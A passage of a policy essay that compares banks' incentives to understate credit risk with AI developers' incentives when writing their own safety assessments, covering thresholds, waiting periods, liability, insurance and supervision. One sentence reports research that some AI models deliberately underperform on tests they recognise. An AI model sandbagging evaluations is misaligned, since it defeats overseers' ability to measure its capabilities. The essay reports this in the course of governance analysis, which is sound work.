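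The period was also mild, so even an accurate long-run PD should exceed the default rate. Governments supported companies through the pandemic, and default rates were lowest in 2021 and 2022. Comparing PDs with a longer average helps a little. In its yearly comparison of banks' models, the EBA (2026) found that PDs exceeded the ten-year average default rate for every type of loan, but the ten years to 2024 still leave out the financial crisis. Default rates on most household loans have been rising since 2022, in some cases faster than PDs, so the margin may be shrinking.

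Casellina and colleagues also did not test whether banks with less capital reported lower PDs. A bank could be too cautious on average and still lower its estimates when capital is scarce. Among the 45 banks, the ratio of PD to defaults ranged from about 0.5 at the tenth percentile to 7 at the ninetieth, a spread easily wide enough to include such a pattern.

Supervision also changed in between. The ECB had inspected the main models, and EBA guidelines that took effect in 2022 required banks to add explicit margins for weak data and uncertain methods. Estimated default probabilities should have risen after these changes whether banks had understated risk because they expected to get away with it or had made honest errors that the new rules corrected. The improvement therefore doesn't show why banks understated risk, but it does suggest that close inspection can remove much of the bias, whatever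 its cause.

Supervisors still find more risk estimates that are too low than too high. In the EBA's 2025 exercise, they judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios, they considered 10% to 13% of estimates to be too low without justification, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Supervisors may look harder for estimates that are too low because they have a legal duty to correct them.

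The EBA can now also compare the PDs banks report for capital purposes with those they use in their accounts. If banks kept a realistic estimate for themselves and showed the regulator a lower one, the accounting PD should be higher. For loans to companies, the accounting PD at the median bank was about 80% of the regulatory PD, though at about a quarter of banks it was higher than the regulatory PD. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the two-models story, because accounting PDs follow current conditions, which were good, and have no regulatory floors or margins. Banks also have a reason to keep accounting PDs low, since higher ones mean larger provisions and smaller profits.

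Banks' PDs have also moved closer together. For corporate loans, the gap between banks near the top and bottom of the range shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. But when the EBA grouped banks by their actual default rates, the PDs of the groups still overlapped widely. As Plosser and Santos had warned, the estimates may have become more alike without becoming more accurate.

### Limits on what a low estimate can save

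Regulators have also limited how much a bank can gain from its models, whether or not anyone detects an error. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed the final version of Basel III, which includes an output floor. Under this floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give.

Suppose the standardised approach gives a bank risk-weighted assets of €100 billion. If its models give €60 billion, the floor requires it to use €72.5 billion, and lowering its PDs further saves no capital. If its models give €85 billion, it can still save capital by lowering its PDs until the total reaches €72.5 billion. The floor applies to the whole bank, so cautious estimates in one portfolio can offset very low ones in another. If Colliard is right about lending markets, a higher floor may increase understatement at the banks it doesn't bind.

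Basel III also requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. Blum proposed this kind of leverage limit, which matters most for banks with very low average risk weights.

Banks are also no longer allowed to estimate their own LGDs for large companies or other banks, and must use the regulator's values under the foundation approach. The ECB notes that it had reached a similar conclusion in its inspections about LGD models for borrowers that rarely default, which were among the models it most often had to restrict. The minimum PD for companies rises from 0.03% to 0.05%.

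The European Union began applying these rules to credit risk in January 2025. Its output floor started at 50%, stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Some concessions last beyond 2030, including one for loans to companies without an outside rating. The EBA's figures already reflect the change, with a marked increase in lending under the foundation approach from the start of 2025. Less than half of all performing loans and other credit exposures in the EU now fall under the IRB approach, though the share is 57.6% at the largest institutions.

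The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority scheduled its version to start in January 2027, with the full output floor to apply from 2030. The EU and the UK already had leverage limits in force.

The United States has long had a stricter floor. Under a law passed after the financial crisis, large banks that use internal models must also calculate their capital requirement under the standardised approach and meet whichever is higher. Once a bank's models produce a requirement below the standardised figure, a lower PD does not reduce the capital it must hold. In 2023 US regulators proposed to stop letting banks use their own credit models to set capital requirements. Banks opposed the wider package that included this proposal, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that regulators would revise the package.

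## Whether the people who stood to lose saw the risk

An output floor limits how much capital a bank can save by underestimating risk, whether it misjudged the risk or concealed it. But exposing bankers to losses can deter them only if they see the losses coming. Bankers' personal finances can help distinguish error from concealment, because bankers don't have to satisfy a supervisor when they decide whether to keep shares or buy a second house.

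Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve for more than 18 years, raised the problem before a committee of the US House of Representatives on 23 October 2008. He had trusted lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders, and *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation* (Andrews, 2008) reported that he now expressed "shocked disbelief". According to ABC13, he called that trust a mistake and "a flaw in the model" by which he had understood the world.

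The testimony doesn't settle why self-interest failed. Lenders may have misjudged the danger, or executives may have seen it and gone ahead because they stood to gain even if their shareholders lost. Sellers (2008), in *Power Point*, reports that one reform Greenspan suggested concerned what lenders must own. A larger stake would help much more with executives who knew the risk than with those who had missed it.

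### Chief executives' shares

If executives took excessive risks because they had too little to lose, banks whose chief executives held larger stakes should have done better in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 large US banks. They measured each chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 by how much the executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. The median gain was about $468,000. They compared these stakes with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

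Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the bank's size, its 2006 return, its book value relative to its market value, and the chief executive's cash bonus and options. Return on equity was 10.5 points lower. Large cash bonuses and stock options, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear link with performance after adjusting for the other factors.

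The evidence that large stakes didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they hurt. The 9.6-point difference was only marginally significant, and the link with share returns was not significant when Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the stake as a percentage of the bank. A stake in dollars also grows with the share price. If investors had bid up a bank's shares because of a risky strategy, its chief executive would have had a large stake in 2006 even if the stake hadn't influenced the strategy. The adjustments for size and recent returns only partly correct for this.

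Among the banks that reported a Tier 1 capital ratio, each additional percentage point was associated with a return almost 4 points higher. Shareholders' money seems to have protected a bank better than its chief executive's money did, although capital also absorbs losses whether or not anyone foresaw them.

Large shareholdings could also have encouraged executives to take risks they understood. Limited liability and deposit insurance mean that shareholders, including a chief executive with many shares, can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. Executives' decisions to hold or sell their shares are therefore better evidence of what they believed than their banks' performance is.

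Most bank chief executives kept their shares in their banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed 80 who held shares worth $61.5 million on average at the end of 2006. By the end of 2008, or by their departure if they left earlier, they had lost $31.5 million on average, including $28.8 million on shares they never sold. The median loss was much smaller, at $5.1 million, but still about twice the median chief executive's yearly pay. More than three quarters reported no sales apart from those tied to exercising options. US law also requires executives to report transactions that protect them against a fall in the share price, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for these and found none.

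Company rules typically require a chief executive to own shares worth three to five times base salary. The median executive in the study owned more than 25 times base salary, so the rules don't explain why these executives kept their shares. But a chief executive who sells heavily can alarm investors and may face an insider-trading case, so keeping the shares is weaker evidence of confidence than it would be for an ordinary investor.

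### Money taken out before the crash

Counting only executives' losses in 2008 also leaves out what they had earned earlier. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up the bonuses and share sales of the top five executives at each of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers from 2000 to 2008. Commentators had cited the chief executives' losses of more than $900 million each as proof that pay was not to blame for the banks' collapse in 2008.

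| Millions of 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman Brothers, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their investment, but the teams at both banks made large net gains. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses it had paid on profits that later turned into losses.

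Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives didn't expect their banks to collapse in 2008, since they would otherwise have sold more shares. They argue that the executives may still have accepted too high a chance of a collapse at some unknown date. In a hypothetical case, a strategy brings an executive an extra $20 million a year in bonuses and share sales, but carries a 5% yearly chance of a collapse that would wipe out $200 million of remaining shares. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the strategy is profitable on average even for an executive who knows the odds exactly. If the bank did collapse, the size of that executive's loss would make it look as though they hadn't seen the risk.

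Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this general view the managerial incentives hypothesis, under which executives gained from excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives with that incentive could have knowingly taken the risks, so the losses alone don't show that they were ignorant of them. But Bebchuk and colleagues don't claim to show that the incentive affected any decision, and they studied two banks already known to have failed.

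Executives could no longer lose the money they had already taken out, so their incentives depended on how much they could still gain and how much they still had at risk. The chief executive of Bear Stearns sold 2.7 million shares from 2000 to 2007 but still held 5.7 million in 2008. At the peak price in January 2007, those remaining shares were worth more than twice everything the executive received from bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. The executive therefore had both an incentive to take risks for short-term gains and a reason to avoid a collapse.

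### Mortgage managers and their own houses

Buying or selling a house is a cleaner test of what managers believed than trading their employer's shares, because it sends no signal to investors. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied managers who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans and selling claims on the payments. If these managers knew that house prices were about to crash, they should have sold houses during the boom, or at least avoided buying more.

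Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in January 2006 and traced their homes through public records. They compared the managers with 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar firms but followed companies outside homebuilding, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't specialise in real estate.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
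|---|---|---|---|
| Sold without replacing, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold without replacing, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold without replacing, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers were no quicker to sell than the other groups, and they bought more. After adjusting for age and for homes already owned, they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005 and 3.7 more than the lawyers, though the difference with the lawyers was not statistically significant. The managers bought especially often in Southern California, where the boom and the crash were larger than in New York, although that comparison is based on few people.

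Their trades cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's housing investments from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the same houses throughout. On this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who issued mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them for investors, the opposite of what we would expect if the issuers had known the market was about to collapse.

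Higher pay could explain some of the purchases. The managers' average income when they bought a home rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But managers who expected a crash should also have expected their bonuses to end, and so should have bought cheaper homes relative to their current income. The average price they paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. The income figures come from mortgage applications and are noisy, so this check is weak evidence on its own.

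Cheng and colleagues found no sign that managers saw a small chance of a crash and bought houses anyway, arranging for lenders to bear the loss. The managers didn't borrow a larger share of the price than the others, and they didn't favour states where lenders have difficulty pursuing a borrower's other assets. Some managers may have bet against housing through other investments, which the researchers couldn't see, but the researchers note that this was difficult and expensive.

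The study uses managers' own homes to infer what they expected of house prices in general, so it is weak evidence of what they thought of the loans they sold. In emails uncovered by lawsuits, people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. A manager could believe that and still expect their own house to gain value. An average over 400 people could also hide a few who saw the crash coming. The results are still fairly good evidence that most managers in the business did not expect a general collapse in house prices.

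A preliminary draft of the same study, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), found that real estate lawyers made better home trades than the securitisation managers. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives can distort what people believe, so the managers' jobs may have made them more optimistic, but the study's tests can't distinguish this from an ordinary mistake.

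### Banks with stronger risk departments

If the people who stood to lose could miss the risk, a bank might do better to employ someone to look for it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 US bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the banks' public filings to build an index of how independent and powerful each bank's risk managers were. The index covers whether one officer was responsible for risk across the whole bank, how senior that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

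Their main measure of risk was the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller losses on such days in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns. An earlier version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), found that high-scoring banks had held fewer mortgage securities issued without government backing.

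Caution could explain why banks with strong risk managers took less risk, since a cautious bank will both hire such managers and avoid dangerous investments. Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks from 1995 to 2010 so that permanent differences in caution between banks couldn't explain their results. They found that a bank's share losses on its worst days tended to be smaller in the year after its index was higher. In the 2010 version, they also adjusted for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance and still found the link. But a bank can become more cautious over time, tightening its controls and cutting its risks together. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that such changes can't account for the whole result, but accept that their effect is very hard to separate from that of the controls.

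Losses in a crisis did not seem to make banks watch their risks more closely. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments than other banks over the following decade, and didn't strengthen them any faster.

The study can't show whether strong risk managers noticed dangers that others had missed or stopped traders who already knew about them, because either would lower the bank's risk. It also didn't examine whether these banks gave their supervisors more accurate estimates. A risk department that protects shareholders well may still prefer a low capital requirement.

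### Failed belief and failed reporting

People who stand to lose from a risk may still give an inaccurate estimate of it, either because they misjudge it or because they judge it correctly but report something else.

Evidence from the American housing boom mostly suggests that the people who stood to lose did not see the risk. Mortgage managers bought more houses near the peak, and most bank chief executives kept their shares. The house purchases are the stronger evidence, because an executive who knowingly accepted a small chance of collapse might also have kept the shares. Neither finding shows that bankers were honest about the quality of individual loans.

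For German business loans, inaccurate reporting explains more. A mistaken view of the economy should have affected all of a bank's estimates, but the estimated default probabilities were too low mainly where this reduced required capital, and the interest rates they charged suggest that the banks had some idea of the risk. Even so, the capital rules seem to explain only a small part of the gap between estimated and actual defaults among the safest-looking borrowers, and the rest looks more like false belief.

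The evidence from the other settings is less clear. Thinly capitalised American banks reported low probabilities of default before those estimates could reduce any bank's capital requirement, so sincere optimism is a plausible explanation. In trading, banks with little equity had more losses that exceeded their forecasts, but mainly during the crisis, when models built in good faith were also failing.

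None of these studies looked at the private finances of the people who assigned the default probabilities, so the evidence on what bankers believed and the evidence on what they reported come from different bankers facing different risks. The contrast still makes sense, because some companies default every year, which gives a bank regular chances to correct its view of business loans. A nationwide fall in house prices is rare, so a lender can be wrong about it for a long time without losing money.

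A larger personal stake would help correct a false belief about risk only if it led people to look for evidence they would otherwise have missed. It would do little to discourage false reports, because misreporting the risk of loans doesn't change how much they lose.

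## How an AI developer's incentives compare with a bank's

Like banks, developers of advanced AI write the assessments that determine how careful they have to be. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. Leading developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, and if a model crosses one, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or delay its release. Some of this is becoming a legal requirement. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the AI policy institute IAPS, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. All three require developers to plan for the risks of models they use internally and to report what risks remain, though the developers still write these reports themselves.

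### What a high estimate costs

A bank with a high risk estimate has to hold more capital. A high estimate mostly delays an AI developer, which also has to pay for safeguards and loses sales to customers it can't serve yet.

In November 2026, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, outlined possible legislation and described steps the company was already taking in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the newspaper sees the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

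*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait before every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Gould and Bostock used a model from Lifland's group, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

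Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay slows progress towards dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. That estimate doesn't cover lost business, and a developer could lose much more than three days' worth if its product reaches customers six weeks late.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would leave a developer with a 13-week lead seven weeks ahead, but would put one with a four-week lead two weeks behind. A narrow lead is therefore probably the closest equivalent to a bank's capital ratio being near the minimum, since the same high risk estimate is more damaging to the developer.

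A shortage of money could have a similar effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a startup running at a loss has to keep growing or its investors may leave, so its managers worry more about falling behind than about a rare catastrophe. Trout wrote this before Anthropic went public in November 2026. A listed company can raise money by selling more shares, but a low share price makes this expensive, as it does for a weak bank. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price the week before Amodei's essay, and the company announced the delay anyway. This one case doesn't tell us much about how developers behave when money is really short.

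How much a delay harms a developer also depends on what its rivals do. If a law made every developer it covers wait 60 days, none of them would fall behind the others, so the law could remove much of the disadvantage of waiting alone. They would still lose ground to Chinese developers, whose models Amodei describes as rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

A compulsory waiting period has another advantage if, like a bank's leverage limit, it applies regardless of the risk reported. A developer then can't shorten the wait by reporting a low estimate. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could still avoid the wait by describing a new model as a modest improvement.

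Caution can also attract recruits, which offsets some of its disadvantages. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies took more interest in those practices after candidates told them this. He also says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

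### Losses larger than the company

Developers lose customers over ordinary product failures, such as a chatbot inventing facts. Trout points out that a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to find out how prone their models are to frequent, visible failures like this one.

Catastrophes are different because the harm can exceed everything the developer owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies and people who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so they take precautions as if the harm would be only $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

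Let x be the cost of precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident given those precautions, L the harm and y the company's assets. Society does best when the company minimises

x + p(x) × L

but a company that is indifferent to risk, and liable for any harm it causes, minimises

x + p(x) × y

If y is smaller than L, the company spends too little on safety. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and safeguards costing $2 billion would halve that chance. (All of these amounts are invented.)

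| Billions of dollars | Everyone together | Developer worth 100 | Developer worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Expected loss avoided | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of safeguards | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Net gain from safeguards | +3.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The safeguards are clearly worth buying, but they pay for themselves only if the developer is worth more than $400 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A bank's shareholders have a similar limit on their losses, but when a bank fails, a deposit insurer covers much of the remaining loss. The victims of an AI catastrophe might have nobody to compensate them.

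The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If buying the $2 billion of safeguards counts as reasonable care, it removes all of the developer's expected liability instead of half, and the safeguards pay for themselves once the developer is worth $200 billion. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei favours this kind of liability but considers it insufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. A court would also have to decide what reasonable care meant for a model whose dangers few people understood.

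Insurance could make up the difference, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. Full cover in the example would cost at least $10 billion, and $9 billion of that would pay for harm that a developer worth $100 billion would never have to cover. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring companies either to hold enough assets, much as banks must hold capital, or to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can see how careful a company is, and to weaken it if they can't. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends the nuclear industry's approach for AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap on liability well above what the developer could pay.

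Trout has since decided that developers' inability to pay large damages isn't the industry's main problem. In the 2025 paper, Trout asks whether developers could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many startups probably couldn't. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share matters more.

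That argument is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but it doesn't cover much larger ones. Trout chose the figure because insurers could pay it, not because it was a likely size for a catastrophe. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in insurance for AI, although it didn't fund the research. The race and the limit on losses also reinforce each other, because a developer that can't lose more than its own value has less reason to slow down.

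Existing insurance doesn't cover most of the catastrophic risk. Trout expects current policies to pay for most small AI accidents but to exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. More fundamentally, an article in Lawfare objects to relying on payment afterwards because some of the harms developers warn about would be irreversible, and money couldn't compensate for them.

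### No yearly count of failures

A bank with 1,000 borrowers should see about one default a year if their average probability of default is 0.1%, and about ten if it is 1%.

AI catastrophes provide no such count. Suppose five developers each report a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 60%, compared with 95% if the reports were accurate. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the reports, because it is only about 1.6 times as likely if they are accurate. Developers also replace their models so often that the ten years wouldn't all test the same models.

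Outsiders can check some parts of a developer's assessment, for instance by repeating a test of what a model can do or by counting security incidents. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it is unsettled how far such tests should guide decisions about risk, or what they imply about real-world effects. Testers may find that a model can answer hard questions about viruses and still not know how likely a user is to start an epidemic with its help.

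Default also has a definition that everyone can apply. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which adapts banking's methods to AI agents, argues that analysts generally can't list in advance the scenarios in which an agent would be dangerous. Some AI models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, according to research cited in Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). Companies that want a loan may also make their accounts look better than they are, but they can't easily hide a default.

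AI developers could sincerely misjudge a catastrophic risk, in either direction, and not find out for years. In this respect, such a risk is more like a nationwide fall in house prices than a German business loan. The mortgage managers who bought houses near the peak misjudged the danger even though their own money was at stake.

### A stake in survival, and reasons to exaggerate

The company Shavell describes can lose only money, but an AI developer's owners and staff could die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. Bankers don't face that risk from a loan portfolio. Trout notes that the AI industry's leaders speak of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) as a matter of humanity's survival, and thinks this belief makes them race harder because they expect the winner to decide what happens to everyone.

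A developer may also think that stopping would hardly make its own staff safer. If the total risk of a catastrophe is 10% and its models account for one percentage point, stopping would still leave the staff facing a 9% risk. Their fear of a catastrophe would then be a strong reason to want everyone to slow down, but a much weaker reason to slow down alone.

Still, exposure to losses should discourage a developer from understating risk more than it discourages a bank. A bank's loans lose the same amount whatever PD it reports, but a developer that reports too little risk may leave out safeguards that would have prevented harm. In the earlier example, the developer worth $100 billion saves $2 billion by leaving out the safeguards but adds $0.5 billion to its own expected loss. The added loss is too small to change its decision, though it might be large enough if the developer also counted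 the lives of its staff.

A developer can also have reasons to overstate danger, whereas a bank doesn't lower its capital requirement by exaggerating its risk. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack is presumably good at programming, so a warning about it can work as an advertisement. Strict rules may also hurt smaller rivals more because, as Mehta warns, heavy compliance costs can favour companies large enough to afford them. The newsletter article *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* rejects the familiar accusation that Amodei stokes fear to protect Anthropic's market position or slow its competitors, on the grounds that he seems to feel a genuine duty to warn people. That may be true, but a sincere warning can also help sales.

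These incentives apply to different statements. A general warning about future AI costs a developer little, while a finding that its new model is too dangerous to release can cost it a great deal. A developer often benefits most commercially from reporting that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous and that its safeguards make the model safe enough to sell. It could therefore exaggerate the model's capabilities and understate the remaining risk in the same document.

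### Thresholds instead of a formula

A bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) goes into a formula for required capital, so even a small reduction usually saves some capital. A developer mostly has to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold. Lowering the estimate gains the developer nothing when the model is far from the threshold, but may save months of work when it is close.

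Banks also can't rewrite the capital formula, whereas developers often choose their own thresholds. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes developers' frameworks as "voluntary, self-authored and self-enforced", though newer laws make them less voluntary and less self-enforced. Mehta notes that in 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A developer can therefore describe a model honestly but change what it has committed to do in response. If the developer publishes that change, it is at least easier to see than a bank's estimate of the probability of default that is slightly too low.

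Mehta would make AI oversight more like bank regulation by giving each model a score:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A higher score would require more testing, independent audits or slower deployment. The score multiplies the factors, so a developer that reported a reach of 0.2 instead of 0.4 would halve its score, as a bank on the advanced approach halves its capital requirement by halving its LGD.

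Mehta expects developers to exploit this and calls the parallel with banks' risk weights "exact". The proposed remedies, also from banking, include standard tables for choosing the factors, publication of the developer's own score beside the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for serious misreporting.

"Exact" is too strong, partly because the bank studies leave room for honest error. Mehta gives further reasons later in the same paper. Auditors have no accounts from which to verify a model's capabilities, and those capabilities change within weeks or months. No central bank could limit the damage afterwards, and markets don't constantly reprice the danger a developer creates. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, but their price reflects what shareholders may gain or lose, not the harm to other people. Mehta concedes that scores and buffers might give false assurance, and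 wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

### Supervisors and reviewers

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that AI regulation should copy banking's use of supervisors rather than its capital ratios. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and delay a model if they saw a serious risk. This approach suits a field where detailed rules soon go out of date. Wills accepts that supervisors might use their powers arbitrarily, become a target for hackers or defer too much to companies that can offer them far higher salaries.

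The European Central Bank's inspections support part of this case, because they found thousands of faults in models, most of which national supervisors had already approved. But the inspectors had years of default data and a detailed rulebook to check the models against. AI supervisors would have neither at first, so they would depend more on their own judgement and on what developers chose to explain.

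*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that bank rules for checking models largely assume a model will behave the same way from one review to the next. That is a poor assumption for an AI system that its developer keeps retraining or connecting to new tools.

The "effective challenge" that American guidance from 2011 asks of banks carries over more easily to AI developers. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, this means that reviewers must be skilled enough to spot a model's flaws, motivated to look for them and influential enough in the organisation to act on the results. A developer's own staff have the skill, but their pay and careers may depend on releasing the model. Outside reviewers may have a better incentive to look for flaws but too little access.

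Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators with this access still couldn't stop a release, but Amodei would let the government block the training, internal use or sale of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects such decisions to involve disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

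## What the bank findings predict for AI developers' risk reports

Evaluators or a government agency with access to a developer's risk assessments would still have to know where to look for understatement. The bank studies offer some guidance, because the banks' low estimates weren't spread evenly. If AI developers respond to similar incentives, their risk estimates are likely to be too low in corresponding places.

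### Where understatement should appear

| Bank finding | Prediction for AI developers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company | A developer reports less risk for a similar model when it is short of money or has a narrow lead | Its reports stay equally close to outside tests in good times and bad |
| The link with capital was stronger for privately held borrowers | Reports fall furthest below outside assessments where they rest on staff judgement or unpublished data | The gap is just as large on public tests that anyone can repeat |
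| Breaches rose sharply once a bank had passed a VaR penalty boundary | Results bunch just below capability thresholds | As many models land just above a threshold as just below it |
| PDs were too low on new loans but didn't fall when existing customers switched to IRB | Optimism enters through new models and the choice of tests, while old scores stay the same | Developers fix their tests before seeing any results, or replace old tests with ones that show more risk |
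| Banks charged more interest on the portfolios they reported as safer | A developer's private documents and precautions show more concern than its public reports | Private and public assessments agree |

The prediction about thresholds has the least support from banking, because the capital formula has no thresholds and the evidence on the VaR boundary is limited. The prediction is based mainly on a developer's incentive to stay just below a threshold.

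There are few AI developers, and no dataset like the loan registers exists for them. Behn and colleagues had 50,798 observations of companies that borrowed under both sets of rules. Suppose a researcher checks whether six developers that came under financial pressure then reported less risk than outside tests supported. Even if pressure had no effect, at least five of the six would do so 11% of the time by chance. Developers also assess their own models with their own tests, so there is no equivalent of two banks rating the same company.

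Most of the available evidence concerns Anthropic, because it publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders review them. If a developer published less, reviewers would find fewer discrepancies. The problems found at Anthropic therefore don't show that it is less honest than its competitors.

### Safeguards applied before anyone was sure

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its framework reserved for models able to help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed this threshold, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

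A bank that behaved this way would report a probability of default of 1% when its data couldn't distinguish 1% from 0.5%. The two decisions are therefore evidence against a simple version of the bank findings, in which a developer always chooses the lower of two defensible estimates. But both companies still released their products, with extra filters and security, so they lost much less than they would have from a long delay.

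Anthropic gave up more for the sake of caution in April 2026, when it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos, from the public. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given attackers many previously unknown flaws in essentially all important software. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes the objection that developers "have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". Such incentives may explain why a developer would publicise the danger, but a developer that only wanted publicity could have issued the warning and still sold the model with some restrictions. The decision to withhold it is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that AI developers understate risk.

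Anthropic has separate thresholds for helping with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). According to gentic.news, a website about AI, Anthropic concluded that a later version, Mythos 5, had crossed only CB-1 but applied the protections for both.

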